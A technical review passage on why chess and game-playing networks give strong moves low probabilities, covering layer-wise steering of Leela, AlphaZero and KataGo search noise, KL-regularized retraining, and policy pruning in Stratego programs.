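So look-ahead was necessary for the earlier solution in a substantial share of these cases. The true share could be higher, because the same information may travel by other routes. But Sandmann and colleagues go too far in saying that the results rule out a failure of look-ahead. The effects are smaller than in solved puzzles, which they attribute to the lower starting probability of the correct move. Another possible explanation is that the network calculates these lines less reliably, which would make the result easier to outweigh.

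### Steering the network toward attack

If look-ahead still works, something else must be pushing the solution down. Since the output so often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured it with the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version whose programmers wrote separate formulas for king safety, threats and so on. For a term *c* and the policy π read from layer ℓ, the preference is

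$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right]$$

where *s* is the current position and *s_m* the position after move *m*. This is how much the term would change on average if the program sampled its move from that layer's policy. In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers gave more weight to moves that create threats or expose the enemy king. The late layers shifted toward moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

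That shift could still be unrelated to the errors, so the next step was to reverse it and see what happened. The experiment had four stages:

1. For each term and layer, they calculated which small change in the layer's numbers would most increase the final policy's preference for the term. Averaging over squares and positions from engine games gave one direction, a list of 768 numbers.
2. They scaled this direction to the average size of the layer's own numbers and multiplied it by a strength between −1.5 and 1.5.
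3. While the network evaluated a puzzle, they added the result to the numbers for all 64 squares at the chosen layer and let the remaining layers run normally.
4. They chose the strength on a random half of the 10,000 general puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

The best setting acted at layer 13 and reduced the weight on the opponent's threats. It raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the strength fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. Sandmann and colleagues then applied this setting to the 8,595 forgotten puzzles that weren't in the general set. It recovered 71.7% of them, although none had been used to choose the setting.

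Fifty random directions tested in the same way had much smaller effects, so just disturbing the network isn't enough to produce the improvement. Steering at layer 2 raised the solve rate to 92.1%, almost as high as steering at layer 13 did. In the forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 recovered, about three quarters of the improvement still appeared in the last layer, so even this early change seems to work mostly by weakening what the last layer does.

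### What the training target would have been

The policy learned to predict how a search distributes its visits, but its low probabilities for these solutions don't match what the search does. In Sandmann and colleagues' rerun of Leela's training search, mentioned earlier, the correct move got a mean of 93.1% of the visits and had the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would almost always have given the solution the highest probability, so the search missing the solution too can explain very few of the policy's low probabilities.

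This search depends less on the policy than the searches described earlier because it is set to value every untried move from its starting position as a certain win. Each of those moves therefore gets at least one visit, however low its prior. The search missed the solution in 49 puzzles, usually because the value estimate wrongly rated the position after the solution move as lost.

The check has two limits. It searched with the finished network, while the actual training targets came from searches during self-play, possibly with weaker networks. More importantly, training could have led to the mistake even if the target for a particular sacrifice was close to 100%. Training minimizes the average error over all positions with one shared set of weights, and positions like these were probably rare, so a network can reduce that error by giving sacrifices a low probability in general.

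The last layer's policy is further from the training target than layer 13's in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but closer in almost 93% of the solved ones. Judged by first moves, the last layer turns about 5,500 wrong answers into right ones across the two sets, and about 3,800 right answers into wrong ones. The filters for the two sets differ slightly, so these counts are only a rough comparison. Removing the last layer would be a bad fix, since the policy at layer 13 is about 600 rating points weaker than the final one.

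When a program searches, the override slows it down more than it reduces its wins. The table shows how often Leela, with its usual match settings, played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles when it used the policy from the output or from layer 13. In both cases it used the full network's value estimate.

| Search budget (nodes) | Policy from the output | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
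| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With the output policy, the search needs about 32 nodes to do slightly better than it does with 8 nodes and the layer 13 policy. On solved puzzles, the output policy does better at first, but the layer 13 policy's accuracy rises from 76.7% with one node to 98.6% with eight. Search recovers these moves quickly because their median prior is 16% and the value estimate usually shows the win one move later. A program that plays directly from the policy does not search, so it cannot recover them this way.

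### Is a preference for safety the cause?

The steering result is good evidence that numbers related to safety and attack affect whether the network chooses the solution. It is weaker evidence that the network learned a preference for safety. Puzzles have winning attacks by design, so almost any push toward attacking moves should help on them. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but they tested the steered network only on puzzles. A useful control would be to test it on similar-looking positions where the tempting sacrifice fails. If steering made the network play those sacrifices too, it would have made the network sacrifice more readily without making it better at telling good sacrifices from bad ones.

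Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, and it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These percentages and the total of 519 imply that about 240 of the gained puzzles came from the second group. An override, in the sense of later layers replacing a correct top choice, can't explain those 240.

A simpler possibility is that the safety terms just distinguish captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves. The solutions to 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles start with one of these moves, so a direction that favored them would recover many of the puzzles without involving safety. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of Stockfish's terms separates these moves from others. Terms that separated them better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles when used for steering, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Three of the four safety-related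 terms worked better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, was only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers. This counts against the safety explanation, because that term is the closest to the ordinary meaning of safe play.

The safest conclusion is that the last layers contain a general tendency against forcing and risky-looking moves. This tendency is usually right, but it sometimes outweighs a correct calculation. It is unclear whether it concerns danger, material or the type of move. Sandmann and colleagues say that they don't know how the network implements the tendency, that Stockfish's terms only approximate the network's concepts, and that they ran the look-ahead and steering experiments on one network.

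*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for a mistake by BT4, a larger Leela network. White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The policy gives this move 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. Lin and colleagues broke the network's calculations into thousands of simpler components, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. One component detects White's pawns. Switching it off for the pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the mate's probability to 90.6%.

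Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations connected with that pawn. They propose that with the g2 pawn out of the way, the network treats g7 as open to a rook attack and so becomes less likely to move the pawn that shields it. Their tests of these intermediate steps account for little of the large effect they found. Switching off the pawn detector raised the mate's probability by about 62 points, while changing another component in the proposed chain, related to queen exchanges, raised it by 3.6 points. Inserting the threat on g7 directly lowered the probability of the pawn capture only from 35.8% to 32.6%.

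The case also differs from the typical forgotten puzzle because the move BT4 prefers to the mate is a capture with check rather than a quiet move. Lin and colleagues present the position as a single detailed case, which can show that a defensive feature is able to suppress a winning move but not how often it does.

Miłosz and colleagues interpret the results on forgotten puzzles as a property of this whole family of networks, including the BT4 network they retrained. Sandmann and colleagues' results give this some support, because they saw solutions appear and disappear in every other Leela network they checked. But all of those networks were narrower than BT4, with at most 768 numbers per square instead of 1,024. Reading BT4's policy layer by layer in Lin and colleagues' position would show whether the mate was ever the top choice before the output.

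## Experiments that change the training or the search

A search that never tries a strong move trains the policy to give that move even less probability. Researchers have tried to break this cycle by making the search try unlikely moves, or by changing the games or penalties the policy learns from.

### Random noise at the root

AlphaZero disturbs its priors at random before each search in self-play. The noise affects only the moves in the current position, which is the root of the search tree. As Trudeau and Bowling (2023) explain in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, the program replaces each prior *p(a)* with

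$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(a) + \varepsilon\,d(a)$$

where the *d(a)* are random shares that add up to 1. The Go program KataGo, which Wu (2019) introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses the same formula with ε = 0.25.

The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution. When its parameter α is small, a few moves get nearly everything. Silver and colleagues used smaller values of α for games with more legal moves, setting it to 0.3 in chess, 0.15 in shogi and 0.03 in Go.

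How much this helps a neglected move depends on the game. With the search settings used earlier (*c* = 1.5 and a move that looks 0.1 worse than the favorites), 800 simulations reach a move only if its prior is above about 0.36%. A chess move with a prior of 0.01% and 34 alternatives therefore needs a random share of at least 1.4%. With α = 0.3 and ε = 0.25, it gets that much in about 40% of searches. On an empty Go board, with 361 legal moves and α = 0.03, a move with the same prior gets that much in only about 4% of searches. Over tens of millions of training games, 4% is enough for a common position, but a rare position may come up only once.

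The noise also has drawbacks. Trudeau and Bowling point out that it changes the visit counts, which are the policy's training target, and makes the program play weaker moves in its training games. If a line contains two neglected moves, the noise can't help with the second until the program has played the first, because it is added only at the root.

### Forced tries in KataGo

A single visit is often not enough. Wu noticed in informal tests that when the noise led the search to a good move, the first evaluation of that move could be negative, and the search then abandoned it. KataGo therefore forces the search to return. Once a move at the root has had one visit, the program makes sure that it gets at least

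$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{2\,P(a)\,N}$$

visits, where *P(a)* is the prior with noise and *N* is the number of visits so far. After 800 visits, a move with a noisy prior of 2% must have had six. The square root keeps the cost down, since the forced share of the visits shrinks as the search gets longer.

Most of the moves that the noise promotes are bad, and the policy shouldn't learn to predict forced visits, so KataGo corrects the training target after the search. It computes the most-visited move's score under the search formula. It then removes up to the forced number of visits from each other move, stopping before its score would reach that of the most-visited move. Finally, it drops any move reduced to a single visit.

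Suppose the most-visited move has a prior of 70%, 700 visits and a value of 0.2. With KataGo's *c* of 1.1, its score is 0.23. If the 2% move has a value of −0.3, the program can remove five of its six visits without raising that move's score above 0.23, and it then removes the last one too. If the 2% move's value rises to 0.25, its score is already above 0.23, so it keeps all six visits.

Wu tested the two changes together by leaving both out of a two-day training run. The resulting program was rated 1276, compared with 1329 for the full version, and needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach a given strength. The difference was small early on and grew later. Both runs used the root noise, so the comparison doesn't measure the noise's contribution. The ratings also reflect playing strength with search, which could improve even if strong moves with low priors fared no better. For a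 strong move that still looks bad after its forced visits, the correction makes the problem worse by lowering the move's target to zero.

KataGo also limits the damage that noise does to the training games. It runs a full search with noise on only a quarter of the turns, and trains only on those turns. On the other turns it runs a short search without noise. Wu keeps some searches long because a short search usually stays close to the prior, so the policy has little to learn from it.

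### Gumbel sampling

Danihelka and colleagues replaced the root noise and the visit counts with a different procedure in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (2022). It draws a limited number of candidate moves from the policy and compares them in rounds. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) gives the numbers for a version with 16 candidates:

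1. The program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each move's score (the score that goes into the softmax) and keeps the 16 moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing 16 different moves from the policy, one after another.
2. It gives each candidate three simulations and keeps the best eight. These get six simulations each, the best four of them get 12, and the last two get 28, for a total of 200.
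3. In every round, it ranks the candidates by their score, plus their random number, plus a bonus that rises with their estimated value. It plays the last one left.

An unlikely move has a much better chance of being tried here than under the usual search formula. Suppose ten moves share 99% of the probability and 25 others share the remaining 1%, or 0.04% each. The ten likely moves nearly always take ten of the 16 places, so each of the others has about a 24% chance of getting one of the remaining six. Without noise, the usual search of 800 simulations would never try them at the settings above.

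The procedure also guarantees that the chosen move is, on average, at least as good as one sampled from the policy, as *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) states in its account of the method. If the program ignored the values and played the candidate with the highest score plus random number, it would be sampling a move from the policy. Adding the value bonus can change that choice only to a move with a higher value, because the new move has a lower score plus random number and needs a larger bonus to overtake the original.

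The guarantee depends on accurate values, as *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states. If the network undervalues a sacrifice, the search can drop it after three simulations. The guarantee is also modest for a policy whose top move is usually good, because it only ensures that the search does as well as sampling moves from the policy, which can be much weaker than always playing the top move.

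The training target must also change, because the search visits so few moves that their visit counts would be misleading. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a target that uses the search's average value for each visited move and fills in the others from the network's value estimate. A move that the search didn't try can therefore keep some of its probability, whereas a target made of visit counts would give it zero.

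The main reported benefit is better training with small search budgets. *MiniZero* (2023) and the textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both recommend the method for this. Miłosz and colleagues write that recent training of Leela can use it, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) treats it as a standard method to compare with AlphaZero's search in chess and 9×9 Go. Better training results don't prove that strong moves with low priors recover more often. Testing this would require comparing the priors of known solutions in two networks that differ only in the search used to train them.

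### Starting the games somewhere else

AlphaZero starts every training game from the normal starting position and randomizes its moves only near the beginning. Trudeau and Bowling argue that it therefore sees too few of the positions that arise later in the game. When the search tries an unusual move, it has to depend on the network's value estimate for the next position, and that estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar positions.

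The program Go-Exploit keeps an archive of positions and starts some of its training games from one picked from it at random. In one version, the archive holds positions from earlier games. In another, it holds every position in the search trees of complete games, including those after moves that the program considered but didn't play.

That second version could be especially useful for a neglected strong move. If the search tries the move once and rejects it because of a bad value estimate, the resulting position still enters the archive. A later game may start there, and its result can correct the estimate. This will rarely happen to any particular position, though, because the archive keeps duplicates, so games are more likely to start from positions that come up often.

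In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit won more games against fixed opponents than AlphaZero over the same number of training steps, and it also did better when the two played each other. Besides variety, Trudeau and Bowling give another reason for the improvement. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so the value estimate is trained on more results for the same amount of play. The win rates don't show how much each cause contributed.

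### Training on puzzle positions

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) started AlphaZero's training games from positions they knew it misplayed. They collected two sets. The Challenge set contains puzzles with several moves to find. The Penrose set contains 53 positions that engines tend to misjudge, many of them fortresses, in which one side has far more material but can't make progress.

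Half of the training games began from the normal starting position and half from a puzzle. The program never saw the solutions. The table shows the share of each set that the program solved with a million simulations per position. Each row adds a change to the one above.

| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half the games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
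| Some start partway through a solution | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More random moves early in each game | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Varied count toward the 50-move draw rule | 94.11% | 100% |

(The Challenge percentages correspond to 2, 13, 15 and 16 correct answers out of 17, although the paper describes the set as having 15 puzzles.)

The program was therefore capable of playing these positions, but it mostly learned the particular kinds it trained on. Zahavy and colleagues trained it on 36 positions from the Penrose set and tested it on the other 17. It got 88.24% of the test positions right when they split the set at random, but 11.76% when the test positions were a well-known position by the physicist Roger Penrose and its variations, none of which had appeared in training.

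In that position, White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black's bishops all move on dark squares, and White's pawns lock in the queen and rooks, so White draws by moving the king from one light square to another. Four of White's seven legal moves do this. AlphaZero's policy gave all seven roughly equal probabilities, which puts about 57% on moves that draw. Its value estimate predicted a win for White, and its search then predicted a loss.

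The policy's coverage was therefore not the main problem here. The scores for the Penrose set don't measure coverage, because a position counts as solved if the value the program gives it after searching is close enough to the true result, whatever move the program chooses.

The Challenge set tests moves. In one of its positions, a single king move saves the game. The ordinary program gave that move a low probability and estimated that every legal move won. After training on puzzles that included this one, the program favored the right move and evaluated the position correctly. The example therefore shows that training can correct such an error, but not that the correction carries over to new positions.

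The ordinary program in this table also went through a reduced form of training that takes less than a day. With the full training, which takes about a week, AlphaZero got 40.88% of the Penrose set right with the same number of simulations, so part of the gap closed without any puzzle positions. (The paper mentions two tolerances for a correct value, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.)

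### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues then trained a team of ten players, this time without puzzle positions. All ten share one network, which receives the player's number as an extra input. Nine earn a bonus for placing their pieces, on average, on different squares from their most similar teammate. The bonus disappears once the difference is large enough, so the players don't keep giving up strength for variety. The tenth, player 0, earns no bonus and tries only to win. The team plays as many training games in total as a single AlphaZero.

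To solve a puzzle, each player runs its own search, and a rule then picks one player's answer without knowing the solution, for example by comparing the players' value estimates. These are the results with a million simulations per search:

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team's chosen answer | Solved by any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, 560 hard puzzles | 85.53% | 87.26% | 94.34% | 96.07% |
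| Hard Talkchess, 200 puzzles | 32.38% | 49.61% | 60.19% | 69.04% |
| Penrose, 53 positions | 40.88% | 40.88% | 41.51% | 43.40% |

The team uses ten times as much search as a single player, which would help even if all ten played alike. To control for this, Zahavy and colleagues gave player 0 repeated attempts at the Lichess puzzles, with different random choices each time. Teams of different players solved more puzzles than player 0 did with the same number of attempts, so the variety seems to help.

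The variety seems to come mostly from the search, not the priors. Across 3,233 opening positions, the players chose an average of 1.26 different moves with one simulation, 2.45 with 400 and 1.65 with 100,000. After one simulation, the choice depends almost entirely on the policy, and the players usually agreed. Zahavy and colleagues also tried to pick the best player for a puzzle from the priors alone, and did no better than always using player 0. A program that plays directly from its policy would therefore probably gain much less from such a team.

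### Retraining Leela's policy four ways

Miłosz and colleagues measured how further training changes the probabilities of known solutions. They had the released Leela network from the puzzle tests play 1,024 simultaneous games against itself, without search. Each training step used one move from every game, for a total of 2,000 steps, or about two million positions. After each move, the program raised or lowered that move's probability according to its advantage.

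They repeated this with four different rules for keeping the policy from narrowing too much:

- One version had no such rule.
- One received an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over all the legal moves.
- One paid a penalty equal to the reverse KL from the original policy, which mainly discourages moves that the original had almost ruled out.
- One paid a penalty equal to the forward KL, which mainly discourages dropping moves to which the original gave substantial probability.

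The size of the bonus or penalty depends on a weight. Miłosz and colleagues tried five weights from 0.0001 to 1 for each rule and chose between them based on accuracy on 10,000 puzzles. Every version in the next table except the one with no rule uses a weight of 0.01. In self-play, the researchers lowered the temperature when the value estimate pointed strongly to one result, so that won games would end quickly.

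The first three columns of figures are for 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher. The last column gives the number of different four-move lines from the starting position needed to cover 95% of the policy's play.

| Version | Solved with the top move | Solution probability, geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Lines to cover 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 60.0% | 19.9% | 30.2% | about 22,000 |
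| No rule | 60.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1 |
| Entropy bonus | 62.3% | 10.3% | 38.1% | 4,100 |
| Reverse KL | 62.7% | 17.8% | 56.9% | 700 |
| Forward KL | 62.7% | 23.6% | 52.6% | 1,400 |

Judged by their top moves, the four retrained versions are nearly the same. Their solution probabilities differ by a factor of more than 20.

Without any rule, the policy put 99.9% of its probability on a single opening line. On hard puzzles, it gave many solutions nearly all the probability and others almost none. Sampled play would solve the most puzzles with this version, since it had the highest arithmetic mean, which is the expected share of puzzles solved. But a solution with almost no probability is very hard for later training or a search to find. The damage was worst in long lines. The geometric mean for mates in five fell from 16.1% to 1.1%, while for mates in one it rose from 91.5% to 99.3%. *Expected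 Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that any training which only maximizes the expected result pushes a policy to narrow in this way, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure but does not remove it.

The entropy bonus kept play varied but spread probability over poor moves. The version with the bonus still ranked a mating move first in 99.95% of mate-in-one positions, but the mean probability of mating fell from 91.5% to 39.9%.

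The two KL versions did better, and they differed mainly on difficult puzzles. The reverse KL version gave solutions more probability on puzzles rated below about 2000, and the forward KL version gave them more on harder ones. On mates in five, the geometric mean probability of the solution was 16.9% for the forward version and 12.6% for the reverse version. The two versions played about equally well.

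Even the forward KL version lost most of the original network's breadth. The loss is slightly smaller than it appears in the table, because the 22,000 is for the original network at temperature 1. With the same adjustable temperature as the others, it would be about 15,000. But the loss was greater in some other openings. In one sharp variation of the Sicilian Defense, the original network needed 13,149 lines, the forward KL versions needed 19 to 24, and the reverse KL versions needed 7 or 8. Some of this narrowing may have been an improvement, if the lost lines were bad.

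### Which errors the training repaired

Miłosz and colleagues next looked at the 6,840 puzzle positions where the original network's top move was wrong. The forward KL version got 1,595 of them right and the reverse KL version 1,560, or about 23% each. The chance of solving a position depended strongly on how much probability the original network had given to the solution.

| Original probability of the solution | Positions | Repaired |
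|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 2,208 | about 41% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| Less than 5% | 390 | none |

Training was also more likely to repair an error when the solution had ranked higher. It repaired 29% of the errors in which the solution had ranked second, 11% in which it had ranked third, about 5% in which it had ranked fourth or fifth, and none of the 186 in which it had ranked sixth or lower.

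If training had repaired the lowest probability group at the same 4% rate as the group above it, it would have repaired about 16 of the 390 positions, so small numbers alone don't explain the zeros. Some of those 390 puzzles may have wrong recorded answers, but it's unlikely that nearly all of them do.

However, a position counts as repaired only if the solution became the policy's top move. A solution that rose from 1% to 20% would count as a failure, although a search would find it much sooner. The repaired positions also needed a smaller change, since the original network's top move typically had only 6.5 percentage points more probability than the solution, compared with 24 points in the positions that stayed wrong.

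Miłosz and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that a policy has to sample a move before it can learn that the move is good. That is true of this kind of training, but it can't be the whole explanation. The training positions came from the network's own games, so most of the puzzle positions probably never occurred in them. Any correction to the policy in those positions had to come from training on similar ones, which changes the weights that all positions share.

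A simpler explanation is that two thousand small updates can reverse a close decision but not a lopsided one. The errors that training introduced fit this. Each KL version failed almost 400 puzzles that the original network had solved, and in more than 90% of the positions where it made these errors, the solution had only dropped to second place. Neither version made a new mistake in the more than 200,000 positions where the original network's top move was correct and led by over 60 points. However, the solutions that training repaired gained about 40 points of probability on average, so the changes weren't always small.

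Another network in the study could help decide between these explanations. Miłosz and colleagues also trained the original network for 2,000 steps on puzzle solutions, leaving out the test puzzles. This method raises a solution's probability directly, whether or not the policy would have sampled it. The share of hard puzzles solved rose from 60.0% to 68.0%, but playing strength fell sharply. Too little training would be the likelier cause if this network also repaired none of the 390 positions, and sampling would be the likelier cause if it repaired many. The published breakdown covers only the two KL versions.

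The 5% boundary therefore describes one network after one short training run. Miłosz and colleagues ran each setting only once, so a different random start could change the small differences between the versions. They also chose the settings in the table from a larger set they had tried. The difference between repairing 41% of near misses and none of the lowest group is far too large for either limitation to matter. It is not known whether the boundary would stay at 5% after 20,000 steps, or if searches supplied the training targets.

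### Does the direction of the KL decide coverage?

Miłosz and colleagues call the direction of the penalty the key to their method, because only the forward KL becomes very large when the policy drops a move that the original policy favored. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute this kind of reasoning in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that the best policy under such a penalty depends jointly on the rewards, the original policy, the type of penalty and its weight. They find that both directions favor a policy concentrated on few answers when the weight is low and all correct answers earn equal rewards.

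The formulas for the best policy make the disagreement easier to judge. Let *p₀* be the original policy, *q(a)* the expected score after move *a*, and β the weight of the penalty. If the scores are fixed, the best policy under the reverse KL is

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta}$$

and the best policy under the forward KL is

$$p(a) = \frac{\beta\,p_0(a)}{\lambda - q(a)}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

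If two moves are equally good and the original policy gave one nine times the probability of the other, both formulas keep that ratio. So neither direction spreads probability evenly over equally strong moves, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues.

The direction does matter when the value estimate underrates a strong move. Suppose the original policy gives a sacrifice 20% and its only alternative 80%, and the network wrongly estimates that the sacrifice scores 0.1 less. The best policies then give the sacrifice these probabilities:

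| Weight β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 18.4% | 18.5% |

At a weight of 0.01, which Miłosz and colleagues used, the forward KL keeps far more probability on the sacrifice than the reverse KL does. At a weight of 1, there is practically no difference between them, and both keep much more probability on the sacrifice than either does at 0.01. So the weight matters at least as much as the direction. Miłosz and colleagues acknowledge GX-Chen and colleagues' argument and base their case on the coverage they measured. But they used the same weight for both penalties, which doesn't make the penalties equally strong. A reverse KL with a somewhat larger weight might have kept the hard solutions equally well.

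Experiments on language models, where most of this debate takes place, don't settle the matter either. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports clearly better results with the forward KL, while *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with the reverse KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) instead changes the rewards so that the best policy covers all the good answers, and reports that this works with either direction.

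The same formulas suggest that the KL penalty didn't cause the failure to repair the lowest group. Suppose a winning move has an original probability of 1%, and the network correctly estimates that it scores 0.4 more than the alternatives. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the best policy gives the move 97.5% under the forward KL and almost 100% under the reverse KL. Either penalty would have allowed the repair if the value estimate reflected the win and training ran long enough.

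## Games with hidden information or too many moves to list

In games with hidden information, a move can be essential to good play and still deserve a low probability, because an opponent could exploit a player who made it often. In chess and Go, a policy is wrong if it gives the only strong move almost no probability.

### A bluffing game

Anna and Carl each put one chip in the pot, and Anna rolls a die where Carl can't see it. A six wins for her and anything else loses. She can give up the pot or bet two more chips. If she bets, Carl can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by adding two chips. If he calls, they look at the die.

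With a six, Anna should always bet. Betting without one is a bluff. The table gives her average result per round, in chips.

| | Carl always folds | Carl always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Anna never bluffs | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Anna always bluffs | +1.00 | −2.00 |

If Anna never bluffs, Carl should always fold. But then she should always bluff, in which case he should always call, and then she should stop bluffing. She can escape this circle by choosing at random. If she bluffs with probability *x* whenever she has no six, her average result is −2/3 + (5/3)*x* when Carl always folds and −1/3 − (5/3)*x* when he always calls. The two are equal at *x* = 10%, where she loses half a chip per round whatever he does. (The rules favor Carl, so she can't guarantee anything better.)

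A mixed strategy chooses among moves at random in fixed proportions. Carl's best one is to call half of Anna's bets. When both play this way, neither can gain by changing, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

Against Carl's equilibrium strategy, bluffing and giving up each lose one chip on average. Both moves are therefore strong by the definition used for chess, and a policy that bluffed 0%, 10% or 90% of the time would have perfect coverage, although only 10% is correct. A player who always chose the correct policy's most probable move would never bluff, and Carl could then fold to every bet.

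The usual way to judge such a policy is its exploitability, which is how much an opponent who knows the policy and responds as well as possible can gain compared with the equilibrium. If *u*(π, σ) is the average result of policy π against an opponent's strategy σ, and *v*\* is the equilibrium result, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

For Anna, this is (5/3) × |*x* − 0.1|. She loses up to 0.17 chips per round if she never bluffs or bluffs 20% of the time, and 1.5 if she always bluffs.

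An ordinary match can miss such an error. If Carl calls half the time and never adapts, Anna loses half a chip per round no matter how often she bluffs. In large games, nobody can compute the best response exactly, so researchers train an opponent to beat the fixed policy. The opponent's gain is a lower bound on exploitability because a better-trained opponent might gain more.

### Removing small probabilities in Stratego

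In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Pieces reveal their ranks when they fight. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a program that learned by playing itself, with a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. It samples its moves from its policy without search.

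The raw policy often gave some probability to obvious blunders. Softmax can't give a legal move exactly zero, and the training settings make this worse because they stop pushing a choice's score once it reaches 2 or −2. If one of 20 choices is right and all the scores reach these limits, the right choice gets 74% and each of the others gets 1.4%. These small probabilities help during training by keeping the policy trying every move, but they are dangerous in a long game. A Stratego game can last 2,000 moves, or 1,000 per player, and over that many turns a 0.1% risk of a losing blunder on each turn would mean a 63% chance of at least one. Perolat and colleagues point out that an opponent can make neutral moves and wait for a blunder.

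DeepNash therefore changes the probabilities before it plays:

1. It drops every move below 3% and rescales the rest.
2. Starting with the most probable move, it rounds each probability up to the next sixteenth, and it discards whatever is left once the total reaches 100%.

These steps can also remove probability that the policy should keep. Anna's 90% for giving up would become 93.75%, which leaves 6.25% for the bluff and makes her exploitable by about 0.06 chips per round. If the right bluffing frequency were 5%, the other 95% would round up to 100% and the bluff would disappear, even though it had passed the 3% threshold. Perolat and colleagues warn that too much determinism makes the program exploitable. They also applied a similar cutoff late in training, which gave the policy a chance to adapt to it.

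A further check removes a move if the value estimate is clearly lower after it, even under favorable assumptions about the opponent's hidden pieces. This seems a safer way to separate blunders from rare good moves because it uses evidence about the move's quality. The check affected less than 1.5% of turns in DeepNash's games against people.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a Stratego site, and at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much removing small probabilities helped. They are also weak evidence about how exploitable DeepNash is. According to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, the Gravon opponents were far below the top level and didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship,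 where players did know this, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9.

### A penalty toward a broad policy

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos, which controls small probabilities through a penalty during training. The penalty is the reverse KL divergence from a reference policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. If ten pieces can move, the reference policy gives each piece 10%, whether it has one legal move or twelve.

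The weight of the penalty starts high and falls during training. If scores are fixed and reference probabilities are equal, the previous section's reverse KL formula gives a move that scores 0.2 less than its only alternative a probability of 12% at a weight of 0.1, but only 0.005% at 0.02. Blunders therefore become less likely as the weight falls. A correct bluff can keep its probability, because at equilibrium it scores as well as the alternatives.

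Sokota and colleagues found that the program stayed weak when they lowered the weight too slowly. When they lowered it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its entropy collapsed, it stopped learning, and it often became easy to exploit.

During a game, Ataraxos also searches. A separate network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out candidate moves under many such guesses to estimate their values. It then adjusts its probabilities with two penalties, one for departing from the trained policy and a weaker one for departing from the random reference. With the published weights of 0.02 and 0.002, the new probabilities are

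$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)^{10/11}\,r(a)^{1/11}\,e^{q(a)/0.022}$$

where *p₀* is the trained policy, *r* the reference and *q* the estimated value. Suppose there are two candidate moves with the same reference probability, and the trained policy gives one of them 0.1%. If the search values that move 0.1 higher than the other, its probability rises to 15%. If the difference is 0.2, it rises to 94%. The program then samples its move from these probabilities.

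Sokota and colleagues tested the search with each penalty removed:

| How the program chooses moves | Elo | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the policy, no search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search with both penalties | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Search without the reference penalty | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
| Search without the trained-policy penalty | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

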